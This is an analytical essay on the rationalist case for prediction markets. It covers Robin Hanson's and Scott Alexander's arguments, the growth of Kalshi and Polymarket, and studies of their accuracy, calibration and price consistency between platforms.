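# The rationalist case for prediction markets and the criticism of its ethics

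## What prediction markets are and how rationalists came to promote them

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so people can read the price as the event's probability. Betting on public events is old, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and later the blogger Scott Alexander argued that it could also serve people who never place a bet. In their view, if traders with money at stake set the odds on an election, a vaccine or a war, everyone else gets an accurate forecast for free, and one that people of different politics have reason to trust. From about 1990, the idea was mostly confined to papers, blogs and small experiments. In 2025 and 2026, prediction markets became a mass business, most of it sports betting. Critics, including some former supporters, say the early advocates underestimated what could go wrong.

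### Contracts and resolution

People in prediction markets trade event contracts. Alexander gives a simple example in his *Prediction Market FAQ*, published in December 2022 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The contract trades at 20 cents and pays $1 if the Democrats win the next election and nothing if they lose.

The two sides put up the dollar between them. One person buys "yes" for 20 cents, and another, who expects the Democrats to lose, buys "no" for 80 cents. The exchange holds the dollar and pays it to whoever is right, so the first bettor risks 20 cents to gain 80 and the second risks 80 cents to gain 20. Before fees, one side's gain equals the other's loss.

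A price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance because anyone with a different estimate expects to profit by trading. If the true probability is p, a "yes" contract is worth p dollars on average, so the buyer's expected profit is p − 0.20 dollars. Somebody who puts the chance at 30% expects to make 10 cents by buying "yes", and somebody who puts it at 10% expects to make 10 cents by buying "no". Each purchase pushes the price towards the buyer's estimate, until nobody with money to spare wants to move it further.

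In an interview for the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained that the exchange in this arrangement splits cash into two assets, "cash if this happens" and "cash if it doesn't", which people trade separately. Bettors can sell either asset before the outcome is known, so someone who bought at 20 cents can sell at 35 after a good poll and keep the difference. The two bettors don't have to trade at the same moment, because each usually trades with a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy or sell at any time for a small margin. At a traditional sportsbook, by contrast, the customer bets against the house.

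Some people buy contracts to insure themselves against a loss. In *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated the example of a beachfront landlord who buys a contract on a hurricane landfall. If the hurricane hits, the payout makes up for some of the lost rent.

Prediction markets depend on resolution, the decision, under written rules and named sources, about whether the event happened and who gets the money. The rules can be narrower than the question suggests. The contracts at issue in that case were about which party would control the House or the Senate, but they paid out on the party of a single officeholder, the Speaker of the House or the president pro tempore of the Senate. This hardly matters for an election, but it matters a great deal for vaguer subjects, where question writers may set very detailed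 criteria. Alexander quotes a question on human-level artificial intelligence that required a system, among other things, to assemble a scale model of a 1970s Ferrari from written instructions. Another option is to name a person to decide and let traders price in the risk that this person judges badly or dishonestly. Neither method helps when the truth never comes out, and Alexander concedes that markets are fully trustworthy only where it eventually will.

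### Real money, play money and tournaments

The two largest real-money platforms are Kalshi and Polymarket. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, authorised Kalshi, an American exchange, in 2020. Polymarket opened the same year without registering. In January 2022 it agreed to pay a $1.4 million penalty and to limit its contracts to investors outside the United States, as Judge Patricia Millett recounts in the appeal *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024). Polymarket has since returned to the American market with a separate platform, which handled about $14.77 billion of trading in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

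Two older real-money markets were deliberately kept small. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa runs, and PredictIt, a project of Victoria University of Wellington, operated under letters in which the CFTC's staff agreed not to act against them. In exchange, the Iowa markets let each person put at most $500 into a market, and PredictIt at most $850.

Manifold is a play-money market where users trade points that they cannot cash out. Any user can open a market on anything and also resolve it, which makes the site a good place to ask odd or personal questions. An annual festival, Manifest, has developed around it. Alexander sees the play money as a weakness because he wants people to correct prices as a full-time job, and nobody will do that for points.

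Metaculus has no trading. It hosts forecasting tournaments, in which people state probabilities, receive scores for accuracy once the answer is known, and build up a record. An algorithm combines the forecasts, giving more weight to people who have been right before. A tournament has no losing bettors, and most of the complaints about Kalshi and Polymarket do not apply to it. Writers on the subject often treat tournaments and markets as the same thing, which is fair for some purposes because both turn many opinions into one number.

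### Hanson's proposal and the rationalists

Histories of the idea tend to begin with Friedrich Hayek, as does a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk by Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus. Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people, much of it local and hard to put into words, better than any central planner could. Hanson only partly agrees that the idea comes from Hayek. He told the Cato Institute that Hayek's point applies to all markets, whereas he thinks speculative markets are especially good at drawing in information.

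Hanson himself came to the idea through computing. Before the World Wide Web existed, he worked with people who were trying to build something like it and who hoped that easier access to criticism would make public debate less foolish. He began to doubt that it would help much, and decided that betting would work better. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) applied betting to science, the institution he thought needed it most.

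Robin Hanson complained that academics are rewarded for being popular and telling a good story, and very little for turning out to be right. He argued that peer reviewers pass judgement without any personal risk, and that when a scientific question becomes political, the press finds the most extreme voices on each side and the honest opinion of the field is lost. He proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions, which he called "idea futures". Newspapers would print the odds as the current consensus, researchers would back their claims with at least token bets, and funders would put up money on the questions they wanted answered.

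Hanson's best illustration is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, some three decades before geologists took him seriously. With idea futures, Wegener could have offered a small bet on his theory at odds of 1 to 4, paying 20 cents for each dollar he would collect if he was right. Instead of just ridiculing him, colleagues who thought drift impossible would have had to bet against him until the price fell, or let the market publicly show a 20% chance that he was right. Hanson also had a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out challenged the established doctors to divide several hundred patients by lot, treat half each, and wager 300 florins on which side would have fewer funerals.

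The early audience was small and already fond of radical ideas. Hanson's *Idea Futures* presented the scheme to readers of *Extropy*, a magazine that also covered cryonics, space habitats and mind uploading. Prediction markets reached a larger audience through the rationalist community, the loose network around the blogs Overcoming Bias (Hanson's own), LessWrong and, later, Astral Codex Ten. Its members study how to reason better, and many also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The old LessWrong Wiki's *Prediction market* entry lists early posts by Hanson and others. By 2024 prediction markets were a standard topic among rationalists. The notice for one meetup, *Prediction Markets*, names Hanson, Alexander and the LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as their champions and lists two activities, a market on paper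 and a party game called "Two Truths and a Prediction Market".

Betting appealed to rationalists because they try to hold beliefs in degrees, and a market price expresses a degree of belief that somebody has backed with money. Alexander describes a lifelong Democrat who insists that his party cannot lose, but backtracks as soon as someone asks what odds he would bet at. Bettors also lose money when they are wrong and, after enough losses, drop out of the market, whereas a columnist who calls an election wrongly keeps the column.

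Another motive was distrust of credentials. A market takes anyone's money on the same terms, and Hanson plainly enjoyed this. His 1990 paper describes Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist whose theory of the weather was ignored by professionals. Corbyn was then winning 80% of his bets against a bookmaker that took its odds from the official weather service, and Hanson asked why Britain should not base its farm policy on the bookmaker's corrected odds. Two decades later, when *The New Yorker* reported that well-confirmed findings in many sciences were starting to look doubtful, he returned to his 1990 proposal in *Gambling Save Science?* on Overcoming Bias. Alexander's version is milder. He takes experts seriously but worries about how a layman or a government should choose between them when they disagree.

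### From a statement in *Science* to a mass business

Economists had more conventional reasons for their interest in prediction markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, traced much of the enthusiasm to the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information. In 2000, Hanson had proposed a more ambitious idea called futarchy, which meant using markets to judge which policies will deliver what they promise. In 2003, the Pentagon dropped its Policy Analysis Market amid a public outcry over betting on terrorism.

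Prediction markets gained respectability when 25 scholars, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, signed *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Sunder and colleagues, 2007). The following year, 22 of them (without Kahneman) published a version in *Science*. *The Promise of Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues, 2008) called group prediction a potent research tool and asked the government to free it from unnecessary restrictions. The list of signatories included Hanson and several winners of the Nobel prize in economics, and advocates have cited it ever since.

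The signatories asked only for legal protection for small-stakes markets, though, with a limit of perhaps $2,000 a year on each person's deposits. Universities, other non-profit research bodies and government agencies could run the markets, and companies could run them for their own staff. The exchanges would make no profit. Brokers and paid advisers could not take part, to keep the contracts away from vulnerable customers. Contracts could cover any economically meaningful event, but presumably not sport.

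The law changed slowly, and at first it became more restrictive. In 2010 Congress let the CFTC block event contracts that it judged contrary to the public interest if they involved unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity that the agency specified by rule. When Alexander wrote his FAQ in 2022, Polymarket was closed to Americans, Kalshi could not offer elections, and most real-money questions drew between thousands and hundreds of thousands of dollars. He mainly blamed regulation for the failure of prediction markets to become central to decision-making around the world.

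Kalshi then tried to list contracts on control of Congress. The CFTC prohibited them in September 2023, on the grounds that betting on elections is gaming and that many states forbid it. A year later the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia threw out the order, ruling that the contracts involve elections, which are neither unlawful nor a game. The court said it was not deciding whether the contracts were a good idea. Kalshi opened trading, but the appeals court halted it about eight hours later, then let it resume on 2 October 2024. Judge Millett called the legal question "close and difficult" but found that the CFTC had not shown that harm was likely.

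The states are still contesting the matter. In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), decided in August, the Ninth Circuit upheld the lifting of an order that had shielded Kalshi's sports contracts from Nevada law. It sent Nevada's challenge to the election contracts back to the lower court.

Trading still grew quickly. Bettors on Kalshi and Polymarket traded $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections, $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms, and, by early November 2026, $3.1 billion on the 2028 race (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*). Elections are now the smaller part of the business. Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*). Sports contracts and "combos", which tie several outcomes into one bet, make up about 85% of Kalshi's volume (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional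 trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*). Chernikova's count uses face value, so a 20-cent purchase counts as a dollar. This overstates how much people stake, especially on long shots.

Little of this resembles the 2008 request. The exchanges are run for profit, brokers bring them customers, and sports dominate trading. Kalshi's plan for its Congress contracts allowed some participants to put up to $100 million into each contract, far above the $2,000 limit in the 2008 request.

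### Two claims and three complaints

Alexander's case for prediction markets is that they are "accurate", meaning that no other source of information will beat them over the long run, and "canonical", meaning that they give a single answer that no interest group can bias. Someone who cannot tell which expert to believe, or whose neighbour believes a different one, can then go by the market price. He says both claims hold under ideal conditions, most importantly when a trader can make a lot of money by correcting a mistake.

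Critics mainly object to manipulation, gambling and unfair information. A trader may push a price to mislead the people who read it, interfere with the source or the vote that decides the payout, or change the event itself to win. Ordinary customers may lose more than they can afford, some of them through compulsive gambling. Insiders, who know or control an outcome through a job, an office or private access, can take money from people who know nothing beyond what the price already reflects. Alexander had answered versions of all three objections in 2022, in a list he introduced as "some wrongheaded, some true but nonfatal".

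## The claim that market prices are at least as accurate as experts

In his FAQ on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that either a prediction market is at least as accurate as a known expert over the long run, or people can get rich quickly by betting on the expert's forecasts. Suppose Nate Silver, who builds statistical models of American elections, puts the Democrats' chances at 90% while the contract on them trades at 30 cents. If Silver is the better forecaster, each contract is worth 90 cents on average, and people who buy it can expect to triple their stake.

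Their buying also corrects the price. A buyer at 45 cents can expect to double their money, and a buyer at 60 cents can expect to gain half their stake, so people keep buying until the price reaches 90 cents, which matches Silver's forecast. The buyers only need to know that Silver has a better record than the market, and don't need to know anything else about politics.

### What the argument takes for granted

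The market price will match the forecast of an expert who is better than the market only if the expert publishes it while betting is open. Somebody must also notice the forecast, expect enough profit to justify the trouble, and have enough money to move the price all the way to it.

Alexander is confident that somebody will notice a mispricing. He repeats the finance saying that there are no $100 bills lying on the ground, because other people have already picked them up, and imagines a Goldman Sachs trader whose algorithm watches for mistakes around the clock. The argument is persuasive when the gap is as wide as 30% against 90%. If Silver is right, someone who buys at a price that implies a 30% chance will win 90% of such bets, and a handful of them would be enough to show that the price is too low.

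Small gaps are much harder to detect. Suppose an expert correctly gives an event a 55% chance and the contract's price is 50 cents. The buyer gains 5 cents a contract on average, but each bet wins or loses 50 cents. It takes about 400 independent bets before the average profit reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling skill from luck. Presidential elections happen only every four years, so they provide far too few bets for this test. The argument is therefore a good reason to think large, lasting errors are unlikely in markets that people watch, but a much weaker reason to think small ones are.

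The claim also sets only a minimum, so a price that simply copied Silver's forecast would satisfy it. The political writer Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, described something close to this before the midterms. The markets implied that the polls were basically right, and he thought the markets added little to the polls. Alexander accepts that a market may be no better than Silver, but he thinks it has the advantage that people who distrust Silver can still trust the price.

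### When an error is not worth correcting

Alexander expects pricing mistakes to last where traders can make little money by correcting them, and he gives examples from his own betting. On Futuur, a little-known exchange that excluded Americans, the price implied only a 75% chance that humans would not reach Mars by 2024. Alexander was about 100% sure they would not. But the market held only about $100, and he would have had to get around the ban, buy cryptocurrency and lock up $100 for a year to earn about $33.

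Betting caps cause the same problem in larger markets. PredictIt leaned slightly conservative after many people who had bet on Hillary Clinton in 2016 lost heavily and left. Alexander estimated that correcting the lean would take about $85,000, a hundred times the $850 that one person could bet. Every election year he made a few hundred dollars by betting against the lean, but it remained. Apparently fewer than a hundred people knew about it and cared enough to do the same.

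Traders may also earn more from other investments. If stocks return 5% a year on average, it is not worth buying a contract on an event a year away to correct a 4% error. Traders could also lose their money if the exchange goes bust, steals it or resolves the question wrongly. Alexander estimates that if there is a 15% chance of this and the price is off by 10%, whoever corrects the price loses 5% on average.

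Long-range questions are affected most because the stake stays locked up and the forgone return compounds. If an event has a true chance of 50% and a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, then with one year to go it pays to buy "yes" below about 48 cents and "no" once the "yes" price is above about 52, so the price can't drift far. Alexander's example is a question about human-level AI in 2050, which was 28 years away when he wrote. Over 28 years a dollar in stocks would grow to almost $4, so the trader would buy "yes" only below about 13 cents and "no" only when "yes" cost more than about 87. Any price in between could go uncorrected. Interest on the stake would narrow the range, and a trader could sell early at a profit if others came to agree. Still, a price of 40 cents on such a question is very weak evidence of what informed people believe. Alexander recommends forecasting tournaments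 for questions that won't be settled until after most bettors have died.

In 2022 he knew of two markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, where a person could make more than $10,000 by correcting a mistake, and he could find no big obvious mistakes on either.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't show how much a forecaster knows. Suppose that seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one event from another. A second forecaster says 100% for four events, all of which happen, and 50% for the other six, three of which happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but knows more about which events will happen.

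The Brier score rewards this extra knowledge. For each event, take the difference between the forecast, as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the differences and average them, so that lower is better:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The cautious forecaster gets 0.09 on each of the seven events that happened and 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. The sharper one gets 0 on four events and 0.25 on each of the other six, for an average of 0.15. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

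Exchanges prefer simpler measures of accuracy. Polymarket reported in March 2025 that 90.4% of its markets were right a month before resolution, meaning that their prices were on the correct side of 50 cents. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, point out that 74% of the yes-or-no markets settled on Polymarket by September 2026 resolved "no". Someone who always answered "no" would therefore have been right 74% of the time without any forecasting.

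### Elections

In 2007 Hanson wrote that speculative markets had been at least as accurate as the rival institution in every known head-to-head field comparison. Alexander reprints the list, adding that he has not checked each item:

- Orange juice futures improved on the National Weather Service's forecasts.
- Horse-race betting beat racing experts, and Oscar markets beat columnists.
- Gas demand markets beat gas demand experts.
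- Corporate sales markets beat the companies' official forecasts.
- Election markets beat national polls.
- Stock prices beat the official NASA panel at identifying the company responsible for the Challenger disaster.

The list is broad, but some of the markets' competitors were weak. A poll measures support on the day it is taken and is not meant as a forecast, and the Challenger case is a single event. Futures and shares also trade in markets with a great deal of money at stake, where Alexander's argument is strongest.

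Modern election models are a tougher benchmark because they publish probabilities for the same races. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) scored Kalshi's first month of election trading in 2024, using data that Kalshi supplied. For the 2026 midterms, *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket's prices on the day before the election with Silver's latest model. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compared the same day's prices with forecasts from the company's "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

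| Races | Markets' Brier score | Rivals' Brier score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 presidency, national result | 0.166 to 0.185 (four markets without caps) | 0.241 to 0.252 (three models) | Crane and Strumpf |
| 2024 House, 24 districts | 0.241 (Kalshi) | 0.192 (FiveThirtyEight) | Crane and Strumpf |
| 2026 House, 415 districts | 0.025 (Polymarket) | 0.029 (Silver) | McClure |
| 2026 Senate, 16 states | 0.101 (Polymarket) | 0.086 (superforecasters) | Good Judgment |

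The markets' lead on the 2024 presidency comes from one event. The models scored about 0.25 because they gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance, while the markets' scores of 0.166 to 0.185 correspond to a chance of about 57 to 59%. The markets favored the winner, but one win cannot show that 58% was a better estimate than 50%. Kalshi also beat both of the models that published state forecasts in each of the seven battleground states. However, Trump won all seven, and states tend to swing together, so these are far from seven separate tests. Kalshi's better scores in 19 Senate races are more informative.

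PredictIt, which had a low cap on bets, scored 0.219 on the presidency, between the uncapped markets and the models. Kalshi's House contracts opened only six days before the vote and drew less than $250,000 in total, and a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's model would have made money on them. Both results fit Alexander's warning about markets where traders can make little profit.

The 2026 results are more mixed. *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* found the markets did no better for most of the midterm campaign than forecasts built on polls and other indicators. The markets did better near election day, as the polls became outdated. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026), which comes from the makers of one public model, reports that their model did better than the markets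 at almost every stage, except on individual races in the final days.

Polymarket's lead over Silver on the eve of the House elections was about 1.5 standard errors, which McClure calls an advantage but not a decisive one. The two scores were almost identical in 289 of the 415 districts. If 415 races are too few to show which forecaster is better, a trader is unlikely to notice and exploit the difference.

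FiftyPlusOne and Good Judgment both sell forecasts, and 16 Senate races is a small sample. Good Judgment and Polymarket favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Alexander's argument covers only forecasts that traders can see, and most traders could not have copied Good Judgment's forecasts because it had sent them to paying subscribers.

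*Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a list of upsets that *The Wall Street Journal* published before the midterms, in which long shots in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin beat candidates with odds as high as 90%. The list proves little on its own, because favourites at 90% should lose one time in ten. To judge the markets, you would also need to count the favourites who won.

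Results from the two election years do not show that any expert consistently beats the market. The markets were more accurate in 2024, but at least one model was more accurate for most of 2026. A trader who had studied the 2024 results would have had little reason to back the models in 2026.

### Calibration across 353 million trades

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined calibration on a much larger scale, with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each span of time before resolution, Le estimated a number b such that, setting aside any general lean towards "yes" or "no", the true odds equal the market's odds raised to the power b. Prices are well calibrated if b is 1, too close to 50% if it is above 1, and too extreme if it is below 1.

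For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before resolution, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Raising those odds to the power 1.83 gives about 4.7 to 1, so a 70-cent contract had about an 83% chance of paying out. Likewise, a 30-cent contract had about a 17% chance. Polymarket's political prices showed the same compression.

Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days, while weather prices tended to be too extreme. Political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, and weather contracts at the same price about 69%. Averaged across subjects and trade sizes, b rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Locked-up money would produce a pattern like this, but Le does not test what caused the patterns.

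The political result is a problem for Alexander's argument. Somebody who paid 70 cents each for contracts that win 83% of the time would make an average of 13 cents per contract, a return of almost 19% in about a week, and traders should have competed this away. On Kalshi, large political trades were also less well calibrated than small ones, although standard theory expects large trades to carry better information. The value of b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. This difference was not robust on Polymarket.

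Some of the apparent profit may be luck, because many trades concern the same few elections and Le estimates that about half the raw variation in b is noise. Readers who know about the compression can easily correct for it, but a reader who takes 70 cents to mean a 70% chance may be quite wrong.

### Economic figures, disease and war

Economic forecasts are among the markets' best results. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared Kalshi's contracts with surveys and with forecasts implied by other financial markets. Kalshi's prices update continuously and give a probability for each of many possible values, whereas a survey may give only a typical forecast. According to Crane and Strumpf's summary of the paper, Kalshi's prices were at least as accurate as the Bloomberg survey consensus on inflation and unemployment. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data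 earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) called the paper a credibility win for the industry. The Federal Reserve, however, issues such staff papers as preliminary work and does not endorse their conclusions. Alexander's argument also roughly predicts that market prices will match a survey that every trader can read.

A comparison on company earnings is harder to interpret. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the finance professor Roberto Gomez-Cram reports that Polymarket was right 78% of the time one day before the announcement, against 62% for the analysts. Bettors on these contracts predict whether a company will beat the analysts' forecast. Companies do this more often than not, so a bettor who always said "yes" would also have a good record. The comparison would be more useful if it included that bettor's accuracy.

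*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared 16 weekly Polymarket markets on American flu hospitalisations between January and May 2026 with FluSight, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project that collects and combines forecasts from many research groups. The markets ranked in the bottom quarter of the individual models and were less accurate than the combined forecast. The mixture of the market and the combined forecast with the best Brier score gave the market no weight.

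There was no expert forecast for measles, so the market was compared with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own past values. ARIMA took minutes to fit and used only earlier case counts. Traders could use the same counts as well as the news, but ARIMA's forecasts were more accurate than the market's in every month from January to April 2026.

Some of the flu prices were plainly wrong. Traders were predicting cumulative totals, which cannot fall, but in the earliest market they put 7.84% of the probability on totals below the figure already reported. That share later fell to around 1% but never reached zero.

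The study covers one platform and less than a full year of flu markets. Dudley and Magdaleno averaged each market's score over its whole duration and argue that this favours the market, since late prices can reflect newer data. The average also includes early prices, so the advantage may be smaller than they think. Even so, the market failed to match a better forecast that was public, which should not happen if Alexander's argument is right. His own caveat best explains the failure, since an average week drew $15,000 to $25,000 in trading and few experts will study influenza for a share of that.

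Fan and colleagues identified 208 unscheduled events in geopolitical conflicts and dated each by its first report on the web. One day before that report, market prices had pointed to only 56% of the events, compared with 100% of 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by central banks.

Across all the conflict markets with several deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen. For example, a week before the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, traders thought a strike was likely by the end of the year but unlikely by the end of the month. A contract on a strike by the end of December cost 75 cents, and one on a strike by the end of February cost 20.

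This is a good reason for newspapers and intelligence analysts to be cautious about treating such prices as an alarm. It is not evidence that experts do better, because Fan and colleagues did not score experts on the same events. A sensible forecaster may well give a surprise attack a low probability the day before it happens.

### Markets against tournaments

Alexander concedes that forecasting tournaments have done as well as small prediction markets or slightly better. He also rates markets as equal to or slightly worse than complicated methods of combining forecasts, which he regards as part of the same family of tools. He argues, however, that a tournament is just another expert, so traders in a big market can copy its forecasts if they are public and consistently better.

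Traders in a small market may have nobody to trade with. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. It compared an ordinary exchange, where people trade with one another, with a market run on a logarithmic scoring rule, Hanson's formula, which always quotes a price. The market that used the scoring rule was more accurate. How well a small market does against a forecasting tournament therefore depends partly on the market's design.

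### The crowd or an informed minority

People usually credit accurate prices to the wisdom of crowds. Many people each know a little, and because some guess too high and others too low, their mistakes cancel out when you average their guesses. If markets worked like this, they would need a large and varied group of bettors. Critics objected in 2024 that the bettors, who were mostly young men, were not such a group.

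Gomez-Cram and his co-authors reject that explanation. They studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026), they simulated each account's history 10,000 times, keeping the events, prices, sizes and times of its bets but choosing at random which side it took on each event. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit was higher than in about 95% of the simulations.

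Of all the accounts, 54,477 (3.14%) passed the test for skill. Their trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome. Another 29% made money without passing the test, and about two-thirds lost money. According to Gomez-Cram, the majority generate most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and their losses fund the informed minority.

The 3.14% figure is weak evidence of skill by itself, because up to one account in twenty could pass such a test by luck if nobody had any skill. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another set chosen at random. In published studies of skilled mutual-fund managers, the equivalent figure is about 10%.

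In 2024, Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and half were under 30, yet Crane and Strumpf found no sign that this distorted prices. People who made a single trade placed 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home area. On PredictIt in 2016, where the cap limited how much professionals could bet, traders' positions matched their party more closely. Registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats.

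If the informed-minority account is right, the popular story about crowds is mostly wrong, but Alexander's argument is stronger. It requires only that a few people spot an error and have enough money to correct it, not that the average bettor be wise. The objection that bettors do not resemble voters is also much weaker, because the price is not an average of everyone's opinion. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) reached a similar view from earlier data and noted the practical benefit that the operator does not have to know who the informed traders are.

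The crowd still matters because its losses fund informed traders' profits. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* argues that uninformed traders can push prices away from the truth, so a market might do better without them. But if they leave, informed traders earn less and have less reason to gather information. More bettors can therefore improve a price even if none of the newcomers knows anything, provided that their losses attract somebody who does.

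The two explanations may also differ less than they seem to. The skilled group contains more than 54,000 accounts, and Polymarket covers sport, politics and cryptocurrency, which call for different knowledge. If the skilled traders are mostly specialists, the market still collects scattered knowledge, as Hayek described, but from far fewer people than the crowd explanation suggests. The test cannot settle this because, as Nechepurenko notes, it does not distinguish an account that is good at predicting basketball from one that trades on classified information. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from insiders.

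## The claim that markets give everyone one answer to trust

The second claim in Alexander's FAQ on Astral Codex Ten is that a market price is "canonical", a single answer that people can accept even if they distrust one another's experts. For this to work, rival markets must agree, and people must trust the price over their own opinion.

### Why rival markets should agree

Suppose the Republican Party runs a market that gives the Democrats a 10% chance of winning the next election, and the Democratic Party runs one that gives them 90%. A contract on the Democrats costs 10 cents in the Republican market, and a contract on the Republicans costs 10 cents in the Democratic market. Someone who buys both spends 20 cents and collects $1 whichever party wins.

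Buying something in one market and selling it for more in another is called arbitrage. The purchases push both prices up until the pair costs $1 and there is no profit left. If the Democratic contract has risen to 60 cents in one market by then, the Republican contract must cost 40 cents in the other, so both markets give the Democrats a 60% chance. The buyer doesn't need an opinion about politics or a long record of bets to learn from, because each pair makes a certain profit. The argument that markets will agree is therefore stronger than the argument that they will be accurate.

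*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) tested this claim on about 102,000 non-sports events from ten platforms up to August 2025. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another platform. Even for the most heavily traded of these, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from the level at which arbitrage stops being profitable after fees and other costs.

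Price gaps between platforms can persist partly because a trader cannot cancel a "yes" on one against a "no" on another. The trader has to leave money in both until the contracts resolve, so a 3% gap is not worth closing if resolution is a year away. The contracts may also have different terms. Kalshi's contract on New York's highest temperature uses the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, so someone who bought "yes" on one and "no" on the other could lose both bets.

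*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025) estimates that traders made $40 million in such profits from inconsistent prices within Polymarket alone. Arbitrageurs do behave as Alexander expects, but they had a lot of inconsistency to correct.

Alexander wrote in 2022 that big markets were usually within 10% of each other but not always within 1%, and he hoped that growth would narrow the gap. He is roughly right that big markets agree. A difference of a few points hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether an election is close, and gaps as wide as the one in his example, between 10% and 90%, don't seem to last.

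However, arbitrage cannot settle a disagreement between a market and a forecaster who takes no bets. Just before the 2024 election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 60% chance and Metaculus gave him 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Alexander said he had been 90% sure that Metaculus was more accurate, and that Trump's victory should lower this only to 88%. His reasoning about a single election is sound, but by the advice in his own FAQ, he should have trusted the market or bet against it. A reader without his experience had two respected forecasts and no easy way to choose between them.

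### Bet or believe

Alexander expects people on both sides to come to trust the same market price, since anyone who knows better than the market can profit from it. Some will still think the market is wrong and bet against it, and he calls it a "civic duty" to take their money until they stop. Others will insist that the price is wrong but find a philosophical objection to betting. He thinks their refusal at least helps people who argue in good faith identify those who don't.

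People have many honest reasons not to bet. Suppose someone with $200 to spare gives an event a 60% chance, and the contract costs 50 cents. If they spend $40 on 80 contracts, they can expect an average profit of $8, but they have a 40% chance of losing the whole $40. Many sincere people would turn that down. Others have no money to spare, or belong to a religion that forbids gambling. The FAQ itself warns readers without special skills that they would mostly lose, and recommends play money instead. It would be unfair to tell people not to bet and then treat their refusal as bad faith. Refusing to bet is much stronger evidence of bad faith when a rich pundit calls something certain while the contract on it costs 10 cents.

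People who distrust the press have a further reason to refuse a bet, because some Polymarket contracts pay according to "a consensus of credible reporting". Someone who thinks newspapers are lying about a war would expect to lose such a bet even if they were right. These are among the people whose trust Alexander most hopes to win, and offering them a bet gives them little reason to change their minds.

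Losing may not change their minds either. A contract bought at 30 cents should lose seven times out of ten, so one loss is weak evidence that the buyer was wrong. People can also leave, as Clinton's backers left PredictIt after 2016. Alexander gives no sign that they came to trust the market, and no evidence that betting losses change political beliefs.

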